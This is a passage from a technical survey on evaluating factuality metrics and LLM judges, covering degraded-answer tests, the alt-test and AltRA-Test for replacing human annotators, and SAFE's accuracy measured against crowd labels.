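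GPT-4 also wrote the harmless edits and may have introduced a few errors. It had to rephrase sentences using negations without changing their meaning, and these versions scored lower on every metric. One expressed "mistakenly believed" with two negatives, which people also find hard to follow.

### Degrading answers step by step

A corrected pair shows whether a metric responds to an error, but not whether it tracks the amount of error. Gharsallah and colleagues tested for the latter with 100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches with long answers mostly from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each correct answer (level A0) and ranked its facts by importance. Most of these facts went into four groups, each a mix of major and minor facts. The model then falsified one group after another, which produced levels A1 to A4 and 500 answers in all.

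One answer is about American independence. At A1, the date of the Declaration moves from 4 July to 5 August. At A2, the year becomes 1781. At A3, the holiday becomes unofficial, and at A4, the colonies escape Spanish rather than British rule.

A good metric's score should fall at each step, so correlations near −1 are best. The study appeared in September 2026, but its experiments date from 2025.

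| Method | Language model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| LLM judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| LLM judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| LLM judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| LLM judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| LLM judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| RAGAS factual correctness | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
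| Claim splitting plus entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claim splitting plus entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

If ties are ignored, these Kendall correlations mean that the methods order 85% to 98% of pairs correctly. Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that methods that check claims one by one track errors better than LLM judges do. The fairest comparison is between the two rows for Llama 3.3 70B, where the confidence intervals for the claim-based method and the judge do not overlap on either measure.

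However, the test suits metrics that count claims, because each level falsifies a further batch of facts. RAGAS's average score falls from 1 to about 0.2 at A4, where about a fifth of the facts are still intact. The question in the example was whom the United States won its independence from, and the answer is right at every level except A4. A judge could reasonably give most weight to that answer, in which case it would score A0 to A3 alike and appear insensitive to the errors. There were no human ratings of severity to show which scoring is closer to what people want. The judges were also fairly small models, so the results are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026.

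### Whether artificial errors resemble real ones

To check the quality of their altered answers, Gharsallah and colleagues had a human expert write versions of 20 answers at the same levels. Two evaluators compared each expert version with the model's, without knowing which was which. Of 80 pairs with errors, 82.5% were ties, and the model's versions did slightly better in the rest. The evaluators' kappa was only 0.11, but one would expect low agreement if the versions were hard to tell apart.

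This shows that the model inserts errors about as well as an expert does, but not that the errors either one inserts resemble those that models make by accident. At A1, for example, a reader could find the error without knowing any history, because the answer dates the Declaration to 5 August and then says that Congress had voted two days earlier, on 2 July.

Other studies suggest that the difference between natural and deliberately introduced errors matters. *BUMP* (2022) is a benchmark of 889 news summaries, each containing one error that a person introduced. These errors were harder for metrics to detect than those in earlier benchmarks, and summarisation models were less likely to produce them. *HalOmi* (2023) compared natural translation errors with errors provoked by disturbing the translation model, and warns that conclusions about detectors drawn from one kind probably do not apply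 to the other. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, makes the same point about synthetic errors in general.

There is, however, some evidence that detectors trained on artificial errors can find real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector only on artificial errors in peer reviews of scientific papers and ran it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector found all 20 reviews that contained a genuine error, but it also flagged 22.1% of the others, or about 250 reviews, so only about one warning in 14 was right.

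The most direct test is whether metrics rank in the same order on artificial errors as they do against human judgements. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, had three language models damage correct texts at six levels, from a paraphrase to a complete fabrication. They ranked 28 versions of seven metrics by how well the scores tracked the level of damage, ranked them again by correlation with human judgements, and correlated the two rankings. On questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian topics, the correlation often exceeded 0.8 and reached 0.96. On news summaries, it ranged from about 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the model and prompt used to damage the texts.

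METEOR, which matches words, and BLEURT, which is trained on human ratings, show how much can change on the news summaries.

| Evidence | METEOR | BLEURT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 0.71 (1st of 28) | 0.55 (15th) |
| Damage by Llama 3.3 70B, with examples in the prompt | 0.30 (11th) | 0.61 (1st) |
| Damage by Qwen 3 30B, with examples in the prompt | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The human judgements in this dataset measure how much of the reference summary's content each summary covers, so part of the conflict may come from comparing coverage with factual error. This mismatch cannot explain why two models that followed the same instructions produced opposite rankings of the metrics.

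The corrected pairs that Ramprasad and Wallace used avoid much of this problem because they start with an error that a model made and then remove it. But someone has to find the error first, so these pairs will contain few errors of the kinds that annotators overlook. Inserted errors can cover those kinds. For instance, a researcher could delete the name that a pronoun refers to, creating the sort of error that FRANK's crowd workers tended to miss.

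## Tests of whether a model can replace an annotator

Suppose an LLM judge matched the majority label on 85% of FRANK's sentences. FRANK's own workers matched it on 91%, but that figure is inflated because each worker's vote helped to form the majority. If the workers were equally accurate and erred independently, a fourth worker of the same quality would match the majority on about 88% of sentences, so the judge would be only about 3 points worse than another worker.

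Several recent tests use another person as the standard in this way. They suit a researcher who has some human labels and wants to know whether a model can supply the rest. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that a correlation or an F1 score cannot show whether it can, because there is no agreed pass mark.

### Leaving out one annotator at a time

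The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and 50 to 100 items are often enough. It runs as follows:

1. Leave out annotator $j$. On each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model, and the share who agree with annotator $j$. (For ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.)
2. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which annotator $j$ does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
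3. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$, where the margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the lower cost of the model.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for multiple comparisons. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, a stricter relative of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows for tests that depend on one another.
5. Count the annotators the model beats. It passes if it beats at least half of them.

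In an invented example, Anna, Ben and Carla label 100 summaries as consistent or inconsistent, and the researcher leaves out Anna. The model and Anna tie on the 70 summaries where they give the same label. They also tie on another 8 where Ben and Carla disagree, because each matches one of the two. On the remaining 22, Ben and Carla both agree with the model 10 times and with Anna 12 times. This gives $\rho^f = 0.88$ and $\rho^h = 0.90$, so Anna leads by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.047.

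With a margin of 0.1, $t = (0.02-0.1)/0.047 \approx -1.7$ and the p-value is 0.046. The model does not beat Anna after the correction, which requires p-values of at most 0.018 to beat exactly two of three annotators. With a margin of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.0001, so the model beats Anna, although she was slightly better.

This is a non-inferiority test, which a model passes if there is enough evidence that it is not worse than a person by more than the margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. The margin is therefore largest when the model is compared with the most reliable people, which is hard to defend if a missed error has serious consequences. In their experiments, almost all models failed with margins below 0.05 and almost all passed with margins above 0.3.

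A pass also depends on who the annotators are. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), a study of how models check the assumptions behind questions, ran the alt-test with three graduate students in language processing. Passing with those annotators is little evidence of whether the model could replace a professional fact-checker. A researcher could also choose weak annotators on purpose, so Calderon and colleagues want every report of the test to include how much the annotators agreed with one another.

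### When nearly every text is consistent

Because ties count in the model's favour, the alt-test can go badly wrong when errors are rare. SummEval's experts gave 89% of their consistency ratings the top score of 5. These are the results for two of the models that Calderon and colleagues tested, both from 2024:

| Model | Ratings of 5 | Pearson correlation with experts | Average $\rho^f$ | Experts beaten |
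|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0 of 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 0.10 | 0.87 | 3 of 3 |

Mistral passed the test by giving nearly everything a 5, while GPT-4o failed even though its ratings followed the experts' much more closely. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass.

Yes-or-no labels have the same problem. If three perfect experts label 100 summaries, 10 of which contain an error, a model that calls every summary consistent ties with each expert on 90 and loses on 10. Each expert's lead of 0.10 is significantly less than the margin of 0.2 for experts (p < 0.001), so the model passes without finding any of the errors.

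Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that weights each item by the inverse frequency of its majority label. In the last example, the 10 faulty summaries would count as much as the other 90 together, the experts' lead would rise to 0.50, and the model would fail. The correction has much the same effect as using balanced accuracy instead of plain accuracy, and anyone who applies the alt-test to factual errors should use it.

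Showing GPT-4o-mini four labelled examples from SummEval raised its share of 5s for consistency from 31% to 84%. The share of experts it beat, averaged over all four qualities, rose from 0 to 0.77. Its correlation with the experts rose only from 0.49 to 0.60, so learning how often experts give top marks probably accounts for much of the gain.

### Sparse crowd labels

The alt-test runs a separate significance test for each annotator, which rarely works with crowd workers because many of them label only a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a paper on guiding language models' reasoning, 288 people each rated ten pairs of texts. To beat exactly half of them, the model would have needed a p-value of 0.004 or less against each of 144 people. The researchers considered the winning rate uninformative and reported the average of $\rho^f$ instead.

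Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, present a version that ignores who gave which label. It needs at least three human labels per item, and it uses a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw $N$ items with replacement from the $N$ items in the dataset.
2. For each item drawn, pick $k$ of its human labels at random, normally three.
3. Make a copy of this table of labels and, for each item, replace one human label at random with the model's.
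4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human table, $\alpha_h$, and for the mixed table, $\alpha_m$. Then calculate

$$\Delta_{\text{adj}} = \alpha_m - \alpha_h + c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1-\alpha_h)$$

5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the 5th percentile of $\Delta_{\text{adj}}$ is above zero.

The last term of the formula is the margin. Omar and colleagues set $c = 0.1$ after simulations with panels of three labels, so $k_c = 3$. With panels of this size, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. In larger panels, one replaced label matters less, so the factor $k_c/k$ shrinks the margin.

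That 10% applies to the whole panel, in which one of the three pairs still consists of two people. Let $d_{hh}$ be how often two people disagree, and $d_{mh}$ how often the model disagrees with a person. If the model uses each label about as often as people do, it stays within the margin when

$$\frac{d_{hh} + 2d_{mh}}{3} < 1.1\,d_{hh}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d_{mh} < 1.15\,d_{hh}$$

In FRANK, two workers disagreed on about 18% of sentences, so a model could disagree with a worker on nearly 21% and still pass. Alpha would have to stay above roughly 0.54, compared with 0.58 for the workers alone.

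Alpha also corrects for chance agreement, which helps prevent a model from passing the test by always giving the most common label. In the example with three perfect experts, adding a model that labels everything "consistent" would cut alpha from 1 to 0.46. The margin would be zero because the experts never disagree, so the model would clearly fail.

### As good as a person, or indistinguishable from one

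The Statistical Turing Test, from *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), also compares agreement within human panels to agreement within mixed panels, but it replaces all of one annotator's labels at a time. It is an equivalence test, so a model fails if it makes the panel agree much less or much more. Its margin comes from the gap in agreement between two groups of people who labelled the same items.

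An equivalence test makes sense if the labels are meant to reproduce the variety of human opinion. But if the labels mark factual errors, a model would fail the test for being more reliable than the workers. When Omar and colleagues turned their test into an equivalence test with the same margin, simulated models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed 3% of the time, down from 98%.

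### How often models pass

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model–dataset pairs (35%) when prompted to reason before answering, and in 95 (47%) when the best of up to five prompting methods was used for each pair. Some of the extra passes may be luck, since each model had several attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

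In 49 of the 71 passes, alpha was higher with the model's label than without it, so the model agreed with the annotators more closely than another person from the same pool would have. Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. All 11 text models passed on star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments.

None of the 20 datasets is purely about factual error. The two closest are SummEval, which is used here to test summary quality, and ChaosNLI, in which 100 people per item judged whether one sentence follows from another. On ChaosNLI, alpha among the human annotators was only 0.28, and it was between 0.23 and 0.32 after adding a label from any of the 11 models. The lowest alpha allowed by the margin was about 0.21, so even a model with 3 billion parameters stayed above the limit on average.

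On SummEval, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed, even with each model's best prompt. The experts set an unusually hard standard here, because they had revised their scores after seeing one another's. The alt-test was more lenient and passed six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, though not GPT-5.6 Terra. The two tests also disagreed on other datasets:

| Dataset | Human alpha | Passed the alt-test (of 11) | Passed AltRA-Test (of 11) |
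|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.20 | 0 | 9 |
| Safety of conversations | 0.20 | 9 | 4 |
| SummEval | 0.60 | 6 | 2 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 11 | 11 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The two tests gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases across the nine datasets where both could run. Because each test passed slightly under half of the models, this agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.44. A published pass is therefore weak evidence that a model can replace an annotator, unless the researchers chose the test and the margin before they saw the results.

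In simulations, where the true labels are known, AltRA-Test did better than the alt-test. With 200 items, AltRA-Test passed 98% of models that were more accurate than the simulated people and about 1% of those that were less accurate. One of the real datasets, which contains photographs of objects, also has correct labels. On that dataset, it passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

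About 100 items are probably too few for yes-or-no factuality labels, although Omar and colleagues conclude that this number often suffices. Their main simulations used four possible labels, and 88% of the better models passed with 100 items. With two labels, only 82% passed even with 200 items, because chance agreement is higher and differences are harder to detect. As with other bootstraps, it would also be safer to resample whole articles when a dataset contains several summaries of each.

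### When people barely agree

The margin grows as human agreement falls, so with poor enough labels a model can pass by guessing. A model that guesses, using each label as often as people do, disagrees with them at the chance rate $d_e$. Since alpha is roughly $1 - d_{hh}/d_e$, the guesser stays within the margin when

$$d_e < 1.15\,(1-\alpha_h)\,d_e, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha_h < 1 - \frac{1}{1.15} \approx 0.13$$

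In simulations, a model that gave random labels never passed the test when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only for data with an alpha of at least 0.2.

Some crowd labels of factual error fall below the minimum agreement for these tests. The five-point consistency ratings that Tang and colleagues collected on CNN/DailyMail had an alpha of 0.04, so a random number generator could probably have replaced one of the workers. Their XSum ratings, at 0.22, are just above the minimum, and FRANK's labels, at 0.58, are well above it.

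### When the model shares the crowd's mistakes

A model that misses the same errors as the workers, such as the unclear pronouns in FRANK, will look like a good replacement for a worker. An invented case shows how large this effect can be. Of 1,000 summaries, 400 are consistent and 600 contain an error. Every worker misses the error in 100 of the 600. On the other 900 summaries, each worker is right 90% of the time, independently of the other workers. Model A is right on 95% of all summaries, including the 100 that every worker gets wrong. Model B behaves exactly like another worker.

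| Panel | Accuracy of the third member | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers | 81% | 0.68 |
| Two workers and model A | 95% | 0.60 |
| Two workers and model B | 81% | 0.68 |

The margin allows alpha to be as low as 0.64. With enough items, model B passes and model A fails, although A makes about a quarter as many mistakes as B.

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test based on human labels can detect errors that people and models share. In their simulation, only 2% of the less accurate models passed when people and models had the same bias, but that bias was mild. Annotators who made a mistake chose the same wrong label half of the time, and the right label was still the most common answer on average. The simulation contained no group of items that nearly everyone got wrong, and such items are the main worry in factuality data. In *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation*,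 Song had experts in seven fields check long answers to questions and found that both crowd workers and existing metrics often missed factual errors that the experts reliably caught.

Calderon and colleagues describe a variant of the alt-test that helps here. One expert labels a sample, and the test compares how closely the model and each crowd worker match the expert's labels. Model A would easily beat the workers, provided the expert notices the errors the workers overlook. The workers still need to be competent, because outperforming careless ones is weak evidence that a model can replace an annotator.

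### SAFE against crowd labels

Researchers can also examine the cases where the model and the crowd disagree and judge which was right. Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with SAFE, its system for fact-checking long answers. According to BTW Media, SAFE matched the human ratings on 72% of about 16,000 facts. VentureBeat reports that SAFE was right in 76% of a sample of 100 disagreements.

With a sample of 100, the true share is probably between 67% and 83%. If it is 76%, SAFE was right and the crowd wrong on about 21% of all the facts, while the crowd was right and SAFE wrong on at most 7%. SAFE would be at least 14 percentage points more accurate than the crowd labels, yet a test of agreement with the crowd would have counted that 21% against SAFE. By the rule derived above for AltRA-Test, SAFE's 28% disagreement would be acceptable only if two workers disagreed with each other on more than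 about 24% of the facts.

The sample cannot show how accurate SAFE is overall, because it leaves out the 72% of facts on which SAFE and the crowd agreed. If both were right about all of those facts, SAFE's accuracy would be 93%; if both were wrong about a tenth of them, it would be 86%. SAFE's lead over the crowd would be the same in either case.

The 76% also depends on the verdicts that settled the 100 disagreements. Random mistakes in those verdicts would move the figure towards 50%, so SAFE's true share would be higher. A reviewer who knew which answer came from SAFE, or read its evidence first, might favour it, which would raise the figure. Nahum and colleagues avoided this in their audit by hiding both labels from the readers.

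The SAFE paper, *Long-form factuality in large language models*, called SAFE's performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of such claims, objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, and compared it to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that the claim would need a comparison with expert fact-checkers. The objection to the word "superhuman" is fair, but someone choosing between SAFE and similar crowd workers only needs to know which is more accurate, and the sample favours SAFE by a wide margin.
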